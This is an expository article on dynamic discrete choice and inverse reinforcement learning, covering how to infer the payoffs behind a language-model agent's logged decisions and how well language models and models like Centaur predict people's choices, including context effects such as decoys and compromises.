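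The payoff of the reference action matters because it affects the value of future states. The example assumed that replacing an engine costs the same whatever its condition. If replacing a worn engine costs one unit more than replacing a new one, keeping a used engine is less attractive in the long run, because it will be worn next month. The same choices then imply that the immediate advantage of keeping it is 4.158 instead of 3.258. In a one-off model, the analyst could set the payoff of replacing to zero in every state without changing how it compares with keeping.

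The assumed noise distribution matters most when choices are nearly certain. If someone chooses one of two actions 99.9% of the time, logit noise implies that its long-run value is 6.9 higher than the other's. Normal noise with the same variance implies a difference of 5.6.

Magnac and Thesmar show that if the discount factor and noise distribution are known, choices reveal the difference in value between certain plans, even if the payoff of the reference action is unknown. In the example, keeping the engine this month and replacing it next month is always worth 3.258 more than replacing it in both months. This difference equals the immediate advantage of keeping the engine only if the cost of replacement does not depend on the engine's condition.

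Researchers usually choose a discount factor in advance, according to Abbring and Daljord (2020). They can instead estimate it using something that changes future payoffs but not today's. Suppose some used engines will get a free repair at the end of the month, which will keep them in used condition next month instead of worn. The repair doesn't change this month's costs, so a myopic manager would still replace 20% of these engines, while a manager who looks ahead would replace fewer. The log-odds of keeping them would rise by d × (ln 0.4 − ln 0.2), or 0.693d, where d is the discount factor. If the manager replaced 11.8% of them, d would be about 0.9.

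This works only if the repair has no effect on the current month's payoffs, which the analyst has to know from some other source. Abbring and Daljord show that, in general, several discount factors may satisfy such a condition. The example gives only one because replacing an engine resets the state.

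## Applying the sequential method to AI agents

A customer-service agent built on a language model makes many decisions in one conversation, and each affects what it can do next. It can ask the customer to check a setting, look up the account, hand the customer to a human or close the case. The company that runs the agent has logs of all these decisions. In principle, one could apply Hotz and Miller's method to the logs to work out how the agent trades the customer's time against the chance of solving the problem.

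The sequential method works out the costs from the moves. In *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) did the reverse, stating the costs and calculating the best moves. Both methods begin by turning conversations into states and counting what follows each move.

### From logs to payoffs

An analyst would take six steps:

1. Reduce each turn in the logs to a state, a short list of the facts that the agent's choice depends on.
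2. List the actions available in each state.
3. Estimate how often the agent takes each action in each state, and how often each action leads to each next state.
4. Choose a reference action and fix its payoff. Handing the customer to a human is a natural choice because it ends the agent's part in the case.
5. Convert the action probabilities into long-run values, subtract the future part, and fit a formula to the immediate payoffs that remain.
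6. Use the formula to predict the agent's choices in states left out of the estimation.

Suppose an agent can make two checks in sequence, each of which solves the problem 20% of the time. Before each check, the agent can transfer the customer instead. If both checks fail, the system transfers the customer automatically. In the logs, the agent chooses to transfer half the time at each decision. The analyst sets the payoff of a transfer to zero, ignores discounting because the conversation is short, and measures the random terms from their average, so the constant 0.577 drops out.

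No decision follows the second check, so its immediate payoff, including the benefit if it works, equals its log-odds of zero. After the first check, the agent has an 80% chance of facing the second decision, and having that choice is worth −ln 0.5, or 0.693. The immediate payoff of the first check is therefore 0 − 0.8 × 0.693, or −0.55. The analyst concludes that the agent values the first check itself less than the second, because it makes the first no more often even though the first can lead to a second decision.

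The analyst then needs to check the payoffs. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that setting each action's payoff to the logarithm of its probability always reproduces the behaviour perfectly. However, these payoffs are usually wrong.

A more demanding test changes what comes later. If the company withdrew the second check, the agent would make the first one only 36% of the time according to the payoffs in the example, but still half the time according to the logarithms of the probabilities.

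### Choosing the states

Vatsa and Eiers tested their approach on a benchmark in which a language model plays customers with faulty phones. Each state recorded the kind of problem, whether the agent had solved it, anything preventing a fix, and the first check in their recommended order that the agent had not yet made. They found only 69 distinct states in 1,721 training conversations, and the last 179 conversations added none. In later tests, 2 of 965 conversations reached a new state.

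An analyst could easily handle 69 states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* compares estimators on versions of Rust's bus problem with up to 160,000 states.

However, these states include only what the agent needs to make a good decision, and its actual choices may depend on more. Two conversations in the same state can differ in which other checks the agent has already made. When Vatsa and Eiers recorded every check, they counted 2,664 combinations and were still finding new ones at the end. More than half of the test conversations reached a combination that was missing from the training data. An analyst who needs this detail can't estimate a separate payoff for each combination, so they have to use a formula based on features such as the number of checks left.

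Vatsa and Eiers suggest splitting a state if its conversations keep needing different moves, and merging states whose conversations never do. To explain an agent's behaviour, the analyst would instead split a state when the agent keeps making different moves in it.

Misreading a turn also causes errors, because it puts a choice in the wrong state and the estimated probabilities then mix behaviour from different situations. Using simple text-matching rules, Vatsa and Eiers correctly identified whether the problem was solved on 95.7% of turns but missed about one in eight of the checks made.

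The approach suits tasks with a short list of possible moves. In the phone benchmark, the state was enough to determine the content of a suitable move on 98% of Claude Opus 5.5's turns. When another model repaired bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library, the figure was 15% to 22%, because most of the work was writing code. Listing the possible moves would be much harder for that kind of task.

### Asking the same agent again

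An analyst can restore a language model's logged conversation to any point and sample the next move as often as needed, whereas with human data the analyst has to wait for people to reach a rare state. Estimating the probabilities of actions that are rare in the logs is therefore much less of a problem.

Sampling can also show whether a state leaves something out. The analyst takes several conversations that share a state and samples the next move many times from each. If the agent hands over 10% of the time in one conversation and 90% in another, its choice depends on something the state omits. In the bus example, by contrast, an analyst could only infer the hidden routes from each bus's history.

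These samples provide only the action probabilities. The analyst still needs logs or a realistic simulation to find out how customers respond.

The restored conversation also has to include everything the agent would normally see, including its earlier reasoning if that stays in its context. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such reasoning on a language model that moved around a simple grid. They combined the prompt from one decision with part of the model's reasoning from another, in which it had made a different move. The model then gave the move that matched the inserted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and gave the move it had originally made at most 0.17.

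### Updates and new tools

When a developer updates the model, the logs contain the choices of two different decision makers, so the analyst should estimate each version separately. Pooling the versions causes the same problem as pooling buses from hilly and flat routes. The new version may also reach states that the old logs hardly cover. In one set of 114 phone tasks, the open model Qwen3.8-27B reached no new states when it worked as usual. When Vatsa and Eiers gave it a checklist and let it reason first, it reached a new state in 24 conversations.

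A new tool gives the agent another option, so forecasts again depend on IIA. Suppose the company in the example adds a second transfer tool that sends customers to the same human team. The agent would presumably keep making each check half the time, but the logit model predicts 41% for the first check and 33% for the second. The prediction for the first check falls less because, as with the second workshop, the model assigns too high a value to the later decision.

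A tool that does something new changes what each action leads to, so the analyst has to estimate the new transitions as well. Even then, the forecast of the agent's choices may be wrong. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose payoffs, estimated from city traffic, might not apply on rural roads. Sampling the agent's choices in the same states with and without the new tool would test the forecast directly.

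### When planning errors look like preferences

The sequential method assumes that the agent knows how likely each outcome is and, apart from the random terms, chooses the action with the highest long-run value. The random terms can account for occasional mistakes, but a systematic planning error changes the estimated payoffs.

Suppose the agent with two checks never looks ahead and values both checks at zero. It makes each check half the time, as in the logs. The analyst, who assumes that it looks ahead, still estimates a value of −0.55 for the first check and mistakes short-sightedness for a dislike of that check. If the company withdrew the second check, the agent would keep making the first one half the time, rather than the forecast 36%.

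Vatsa and Eiers have direct evidence that language models plan imperfectly. They used a simulated coding task with 46 states, in which each move cost a known number of minutes and the true probability of each outcome was known. They compared a language model's own choices to those of a solver, a standard algorithm that calculates the best move in each state:

| How the moves were chosen | Minutes per task | Same move as the solver with true probabilities |
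|---|---|---|
| Solver, true probabilities | 29.94 | |
| Solver, probabilities estimated by a language model | 29.94 | |
| Language model, quick judgement | 32.96 | 54% of states |
| Language model, after reasoning | 32.21 | 59% of states |

The solver did just as well with a language model's estimates as with the true probabilities, so poor estimates do not explain the gap. An analyst who assumed good planning would have to attribute the model's moves to preferences about something besides minutes.

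Following the model's choices took only 8% to 10% more time than following the solver's, even though the two differed in over 40% of states. Many of the differences must therefore have been between nearly equal moves or in states that the agent rarely reached. The evidence is also limited because Claude wrote the simulated task. In addition, the choices made after reasoning came from an older version of Claude than the quick judgements, so the gap for reasoned choices may be overstated.

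In the phone benchmark, a good rule for saving the customer's time is to start with the check that finds the most faults per turn, within the order of stages set by the troubleshooting guide. Asking whether the customer is abroad takes 1.2 turns and reveals a fault in 74% of picture-messaging cases. Checking the network mode takes 1.6 turns and reveals one in 51%. Claude Opus 5.5 nevertheless tended to check the network mode first. To make that order the best one, an analyst would have to assume that the travel question took at least 2.3 turns, nearly twice the actual number. The model may have lacked or not used information about how common each fault was.

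In one test, Qwen3.8-27B failed 83 of 114 tasks, and in 76 of those it handed the customer to a human while useful moves remained. The sequential method could represent this as a strong preference for hand-overs. But adding a checklist to the prompt raised the number of solved tasks from 31 to 69, and also letting the model reason raised it to 103. This suggests that the model often failed to work through the available checks. It may still have preferred hand-overs, because the checklist is also an instruction and could have overridden that preference.

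An analyst can ask the language model for its probability estimates, or change only what happens later and see whether its current choice changes. The analyst can also include limited planning in the model of behaviour. The RHIP estimator, listed in econirl's guide to estimators, does this by making the planning horizon part of the model. Rawat and Rust report relatively little work on inferring the goals of people who plan imperfectly, or on distinguishing poor planning from mistaken beliefs.

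### Inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists call the same problem inverse reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn as much reward as possible. The inverse method infers the reward that would explain observed behaviour. Economists mainly want to forecast behaviour under new conditions, while computer scientists often want a reward they can use to train a machine. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips.

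The version closest to the economists' method is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues began developing in 2008. The analyst describes behaviour using features, such as the number of checks and transfers per conversation. Many patterns of behaviour have the same average features as the logs, so the method selects the most random one (the one with the highest entropy).

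A single decision shows why this leads to the logit formula. Let f_i be the feature of option i and p_i its probability. To maximise −sum_i p_i ln p_i while keeping the average feature at its observed value and the probabilities adding up to one, we set the derivative for each option to zero:

−ln p_i − 1 + w f_i + m = 0

w and m are the multipliers for the two constraints. Solving for p_i shows that it is proportional to exp(w f_i), which is the logit formula with w f_i as the option's value. In a sequence of decisions, long-run values replace w f_i.

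*Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this approach allows for demonstrators who do not always act optimally. But the approach treats their deviations as random, so it does not solve the problem of systematic planning errors.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that the economists' model and the maximum-entropy model give identical choice probabilities for the same payoffs and discount factor when their scales match, so no one can tell them apart from a record of states and actions. They differ only in how they explain the randomness in choices. Economists attribute it to influences that the analyst can't see, while the maximum-entropy model assumes that the chooser benefits from varying its actions. In a language model, at least some of the randomness comes from sampling tokens.

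The two methods also agree in practice when the assumptions hold. In econirl's simulated bus problem, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning gave the same average estimates of both costs as the economists' full solution.

*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) combines the two fields. It introduces GLADIUS, the neural-network method in the same benchmark, for both kinds of problem. The method learns from recorded sequences without a separate model of how one state leads to the next. This could help with customer-service logs, because customers' replies are hard to model. GLADIUS still needs a reference action.

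*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that an analyst can estimate some quantities without fixing a reference payoff, as Magnac and Thesmar found for certain plans.

### Estimates for language-model agents

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests using inverse reinforcement learning to examine the objectives that training gives a language model. Very few researchers have estimated such models from a language-model agent's sequences of decisions, and no published study appears to carry out all six steps on an agent's logs. Buchanan and Foster based their risk-aversion estimates on one-off choices.

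The closest study is by Okcu and colleagues, who had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. Each prompt showed the whole grid and whether the model had the key, but no earlier moves, which avoided the problem of missing history. From 3,194 decisions, they used the model's internal activity to estimate a value for each state, assuming that the model tended to move to the neighbouring state with the highest value. This one-step method does not separate immediate payoffs from future ones, so it estimates how desirable each state is but does not identify the agent's ultimate goals.

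In states left out of the estimation, the method predicted 45.2% of the moves the model made after reasoning and 29.2% of those it made immediately, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. In a separate grid, it predicted 45.4% of the model's moves but 96.0% of those of a planner that always took a shortest route. The method can therefore recover useful values from consistent, well-planned behaviour, but a single set of values described the language model much less well. Some of this gap could come from random sampling, which makes individual moves harder to predict.

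Okcu and colleagues also examined three cases in which the model walked into a wall. When they asked it separately about each position, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. An analyst who assumed good planning could explain those moves only as noise or as a preference for staying in place.

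## Using a language model to predict people's choices

A booking agent that acts for a guest should not change its choice of hotel because the website has added a worse and more expensive room. But if the extra room leads real guests to choose differently, a hotel chain's forecast of its bookings should change too. Even if the chain uses the same language model for both jobs, a perfect score on independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) could be a fault in the forecaster. The same goes for strong transitivity, which people regularly break. Training a model to ignore irrelevant options, as Buchanan and Foster did, may make it worse at predicting people who don't ignore them.

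### How people respond to an added option

Psychologists study three main context effects, called similarity, attraction and compromise.

The similarity effect occurs when a new option takes most of its share from the option it resembles, as in the bus example. Amos Tversky found it in 1972 in choices between gambles and between college applicants.

In the attraction effect, adding a decoy, an option that is worse than an existing one in every respect, can increase the share of people who choose the existing option, as Joel Huber and colleagues showed in 1982. A new option similar to an existing one therefore tends to reduce the existing option's share if the two are about equally good, and to increase it if the new option is clearly worse.

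The compromise effect favours an option that becomes the middle one when another is added. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Tversky and Simonson with cameras of low, medium and high price and quality. People offered only the low and medium cameras split about evenly. In another group, which was also offered the high camera, about a quarter chose the low one, half the medium one and a quarter the high one. The ratio of medium to low went from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates IIA. But the medium camera's share did not rise, so a random utility model can still fit the result if it makes the odd assumption that everyone who chose the high camera preferred the low one to the medium one.

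*Multialternative Decision by Sampling* explains that the three effects together conflict with the logit model and with any other model that gives each option a single value and makes the probability of choosing it rise with that value and fall as its rivals' values rise.

The attraction effect has replicated better than the compromise effect in two later experiments. In *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour*, people choosing among gambles picked dominated decoys only 2% of the time, but the decoys influenced their choices between the other two gambles. Compromise options had a weaker influence. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested both effects on 501 people, using new descriptions of printers, televisions and phone plans. It found a significant attraction effect but no compromise effect on average,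 although people who took longer to decide did show one.

The missing compromise effect may be partly due to how they measured it. They appear to have measured the middle option's share of all choices. Tversky and Simonson's cameras would also show no effect by that measure, because the medium camera got half the choices both times. *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* (Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp, 2022) found problems with another common measure, so some published effect sizes may be unreliable too.

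A good predictor should therefore show only the context effects that people show when choosing among the same products.

### How to judge a predictor

The most common measure of how well a model predicts choices is held-out likelihood, the probability it assigns to choices that were not used to fit it. Analysts usually average the logarithms of these probabilities, and the exponential of that average is the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the chosen options. A retailer may care more about market shares, which can be predicted correctly even if many individual predictions are wrong. Analysts can also fit the same choice model to people's choices and to the language model's, then compare the estimated trade-offs. Another test is to add an option and check whether the predicted shares change as people's do.

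A model can do perfectly on familiar menus and still fail when an option joins them. Suppose some of a cinema chain's branches sell small and large popcorn, and others sell small and medium. The chain fits a logit model to the sales and then offers all three sizes, with the medium costing almost as much as the large. The shares in this invented example are:

| Menu | What people buy | What the logit model predicts |
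|---|---|---|
| Small, large | 60%, 40% | 60%, 40% |
| Small, medium | 80%, 20% | 80%, 20% |
| Small, medium, large | 45%, 5%, 50% | 52%, 13%, 35% |

The model fits both old menus exactly. On the new one, it predicts that sales of the large size will fall, but they actually rise, because the medium makes the large look like a bargain. If the chain relied on the prediction, it would prepare about 350 large portions for every 1,000 customers but need 500.

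Held-out likelihood would barely reveal the mistake. On the new menu, the logit model gives people's choices a typical probability of 0.40, and a model using the true shares would reach only 0.42. A small gain in likelihood can therefore matter a lot to a forecaster, and a good likelihood doesn't show that a model handles new options correctly.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model that has information about a particular person and answers as that person would. Peng and colleagues built theirs by giving GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions, on subjects from personality to shopping. They then ran 19 new studies on the people and their twins, covering 164 outcomes.

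They measured accuracy as one minus the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the answer scale. They also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation between people's answers and their twins':

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
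| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The extra answers improved the correlation but hardly changed the accuracy. This is possible because predictions can get better at ranking people without getting closer to their actual answers. Suppose two people answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Predictions of 3 and 3 are each off by one point, and so are predictions of 3 and 5, but only the second pair shows which person gave the higher answer.

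The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues estimate that the twins' average answer is about as accurate as the average from a survey of ten people.

In the study of context effects, the twins and the 501 people chose once from a pair, once from a menu with a decoy, and once from a menu that made one option the compromise. The decoy did not produce an attraction effect in the twins, and the estimate was slightly negative. One possible reason is that the twins already chose the option the decoy was meant to favour far more often than people did. If people had chosen it half the time, the estimated gap would mean that the twins chose it about 94% of the time, leaving little room for a decoy to raise its share.

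The twins chose the middle option significantly less often on the compromise menus than on the pairs. Peng and colleagues treat this as a reversed compromise effect. But adding a third option that is sometimes chosen lowers the others' shares even when IIA holds, so the drop alone doesn't show that the twins avoid compromises.

The twins correctly predicted 58% of people's choices from pairs, 59% from decoy menus and 55% from compromise menus. Peng and colleagues compare the last two figures with 33% for random guessing among three options. That baseline is too low for the decoy menus if people almost never choose a dominated decoy, as in the gambling experiment, because someone who ruled out the decoy and guessed between the other two options would be right nearly half the time.

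Another of the 19 studies, which tested whether people tend to keep the default option, shows why the products had to be new. In a famous scenario about organ donation, the default had no significant effect on people but a large one on the twins. When the default was to be a donor, 88% of the twins stayed registered, compared with 61% of people. In a less familiar scenario about green energy, the default affected people but had no significant effect on the twins. The language model was probably reproducing the published result of the organ donation experiment from its training data. A predictor that shows a famous context effect with the original products may also be reproducing a published result.

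Peng and colleagues also built twins with GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3 Pro, but none performed significantly better overall than GPT-4.1.

### Comparing trade-offs

A model may correctly predict the share of people who choose each product but for the wrong reasons, which could lead to errors when prices or products change. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* tested 12 models, and all of them chose premium products more often when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure, as people do. According to the theory behind the study, people do this because they pay more attention to quality and less to price when buying for pleasure. The researchers could test ten of the models for both changes by varying price and quality separately. Only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt showed both. The researchers did not run the experiment on people, so this figure compares the models with the theory's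 predictions.

In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) compared language models' trade-offs with people's. In an earlier survey experiment, Americans acted as immigration officials and chose between pairs of applicants who differed in nine respects, including education, job plans and country of origin. Mao and Zhao gave 10,000 random pairs of the same kind to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then fitted a logit model to each set of choices.

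Job plans mattered most in the choices of people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and all three favoured applicants with more education. But GPT-4's choices were more extreme. An earlier unauthorised entry to the United States lowered an applicant's chance of selection by 28.7 percentage points with people and 34.7 points with GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 almost always rejected such applicants.

Some of this difference could come from the model's higher scale, as in the experiments by Cherep and colleagues. But scale can't explain all of it, because higher scale would have strengthened the other effects too. Fleeing persecution rather than joining family raised an applicant's chance by 11.6 points with people and 15.6 with GPT-4, a much smaller difference than for unauthorised entry. GPT-4 therefore seems to have given unauthorised entry more weight relative to other facts than people did.

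Agreement with survey respondents is evidence that a model can predict the public's preferences. Mao and Zhao also take it as a sign that language models could help to decide real cases, but that is a different task, because the public's preferences may be unfair or contrary to immigration law. The experiment also used only pairs of applicants, so it can't show how the models or people would respond to a third.

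Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *XChoice*, applied the same idea to how people divide their day. They gave five language models the age, education, earnings, sex, race and marital status of each of 4,307 respondents to the American Time Use Survey. The models divided 24 hours between work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and everything else. Qi and colleagues estimated how much each characteristic affected the time spent on each activity, both for people and for each model.

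The study compared the models' estimates with people's in two ways. Cosine similarity ignores overall scale and is 1 if a model gives the characteristics the same relative weights as people's data do, and negative if the weights tend to point in the opposite direction. The average gap between coefficients also grows if a model has the right relative weights but responds too strongly to all of the characteristics. Claude 3.7 came closest to people by both measures, with a similarity of 0.78 for work and an average gap of 0.094. Qwen 2.5 was furthest away, with negative similarity for all three main activities and an average gap of 0.189.

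The largest well-measured errors were for race and marriage. With the other characteristics held constant, Black respondents spent more time on leisure relative to "everything else" (a coefficient of 0.164). The coefficients for Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o had the opposite sign.

The published formula makes the coefficients hard to interpret. It gives each activity a share of the day in proportion to a weighted sum of the person's characteristics, and Qi and colleagues set all the weights for "everything else" to zero. As written, the formula implies that nobody spends any time on "everything else", but respondents spent almost six hours a day on it. Qi and colleagues may have used exponentials in the estimation, as a logit model does. With either formula, the ratio of time spent on work to time spent on leisure doesn't depend on what other activities are available. The method therefore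 assumes a form of IIA for both people and language models, and can't test whether they respond the same way when a new activity becomes available.

### When people and agents get the same warning

A language model can also mispredict how people respond to a message when the options stay the same. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), people and AI agents played a game in which everyone repeatedly chose between two roads. Each road takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of players on it, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip.

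Some groups saw both roads' travel times from the previous round. Others saw a tip that named the less crowded road, with a warning that many drivers were expected to switch to it. The table compares groups of 20 people with groups of 20 agents that used GPT-5.4 mini:

| Players and message | Chose the road that had been less crowded | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| People, travel times | 51% | 62 |
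| People, tip and warning | 51% | 62 |
| Agents, travel times | 71% | 73 |
| Agents, tip and warning | 3% | 96 |

Nearly all the agents avoided the recommended road and stayed in the traffic jam on the other one. In larger groups of 50, a single agent could typically have saved 69 minutes by switching. The tip without the warning caused no such jam, and the average trip took 64 minutes.

Ezaki and colleagues studied agents that act for drivers, not simulated people. But a city that used these agents to test the warning would have expected a jam that did not happen with people. The comparison is inexact because the two experiments took place at different times and with different incentives.

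People's and agents' choices shifted in opposite directions only when they shared the roads. In groups of 5 people and 15 agents, who all saw the tip and warning, people took the recommended road 91% of the time and agents at most 2%. The people's trips averaged 44 minutes and the agents' 80. Even a perfect model of how people behave among themselves would have predicted 51%, because it would not have accounted for most of the other drivers being agents.

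In the all-human groups, the average trip was almost the same as if twenty people had chosen by tossing coins, but this average hid differences between people. Some participants regularly took the less crowded road and others regularly avoided it, and these habits were stable from one half of the session to the other (correlations of 0.73 and 0.81). The agents differed much less from one another.

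The agents' responses depended on the model. The warning also made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash agents less likely to take the recommended road, but their groups never settled on one road. Agents using GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, at its default reasoning setting caused a lasting jam even when the tip came without the warning.

### Models trained on people's choices

General language models learn mostly from text, so one remedy is to train them on people's choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.1 70B in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* and called the result Centaur. Their data came from 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. They described each experiment in words and trained the model to predict only the participants' responses.

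The next table converts their results into the typical probability of the option people chose. The specialised models are ones that psychologists built for the kind of task in question:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without this training | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

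In the last test, people repeatedly chose among three options, like slot machines, and learned from the results which paid best. Centaur's training data included such tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with three. The specialised model did little better than guessing, which would give 0.33.

This is good evidence that Centaur can predict choices from a menu of a new length, but it is not a test of IIA, because the experiment did not add a third machine to a fixed pair. Centaur's input also included each person's earlier choices in the same session, which help a lot in predicting the next one. Suppose someone plays one machine for 50 rounds and the other for the next 50. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first, even though it doesn't explain why the person switched. A retailer forecasting sales of a new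 product has no such record of earlier choices.

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) had Centaur play whole sessions, feeding its own choices back to it. In one task, the better of two machines became the worse one halfway through. Centaur was better than Llama at predicting the next choice of a simulated learner, but when it played by itself, it adapted less well to the change and in some runs never switched machines.

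Another task gave players either one free choice or six. People explore more when they have six, because they have more chances to use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce this difference, although Binz and colleagues had reported that it explored about as much as people in the same task. The two teams summarised behaviour differently, which may explain the disagreement. In a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data, a specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did and also played more like people.

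Liu and Ding (2025) tested how much Centaur relies on information about the task in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* They chose four tasks that Centaur predicted especially well and removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still beat the specialised models in all four tasks. When they kept only the sequence of responses, Centaur beat the specialised models in two. It always did best with the original instructions, so it was using them to some extent.

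Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns and doesn't really understand instructions. The test with the false instruction is weak evidence for this. Participants never received that instruction, and their earlier choices in the prompt showed they weren't following it, so a good predictor should have ignored it. The test with only the responses is stronger evidence, because it shows that patterns in past answers can be enough to beat a specialised model even when the options are hidden.

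Other critics argue that predicting behaviour is not the same as explaining it. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. These objections matter less to someone who only needs to predict choices, as long as the model stays accurate when the options change.

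New experiments also provide some favourable evidence. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of choice using Centaur in place of human participants. Some of these theories also held for people in experiments set aside for testing.

### Comparisons with standard choice models

Researchers should also compare a language model with the simpler, specialised models it might replace, though the result can depend on how they test the models. Namazova and colleagues point out that testing on new people, as Binz and colleagues did, puts the specialised models at a disadvantage, because psychologists usually fit such a model to some of a person's choices and then use it to predict the same person's other choices.

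Ezaki and colleagues included a standard model in their road game, in which simulated drivers learn travel times from experience and choose by the logit formula. When these drivers saw the previous round's travel times, they switched roads in large numbers and caused more crowding than the GPT agents did, while people stayed close to an even split. The warning had no effect on the simulated drivers because the formula can't represent a sentence. Language models can read such messages, but this is an advantage only if they respond as people do. The logit drivers were a comparison for the agents, so their results don't show how well a logit model fitted to people would have done.

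Language models without special training do not yet predict people's choices well enough to replace respondents in surveys about products. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Responses?* (2025) tested several on a survey about home heating. The best, DeepSeek-R1, predicted 77% of choices correctly on average, which the researchers consider too low for practical use. How good 77% is also depends on how many respondents chose the same option. If 70% did, always predicting that option would be right 70% of the time.

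Training a model on human choices doesn't guarantee that it will predict them better than other models. Peng and colleagues built digital twins with Centaur, a version of Llama trained on human choices. These twins were more accurate than twins built with the original Llama but less accurate than those built with GPT-4.1. Centaur was trained to answer one question at a time, and the studies asked several at once, which may have lowered its accuracy.

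The most useful test for a retailer with a new product would be to give the same sales records to a language model and several choice models, leaving out every menu that contains the product. The choice models should include a nested logit and one with menu-dependent values. The retailer would then compare each model's predicted change in shares with the actual change. Peng and colleagues tested added options but compared the twins' choices only with random guessing. Binz and colleagues used stronger baselines but did not add an option to a fixed menu.
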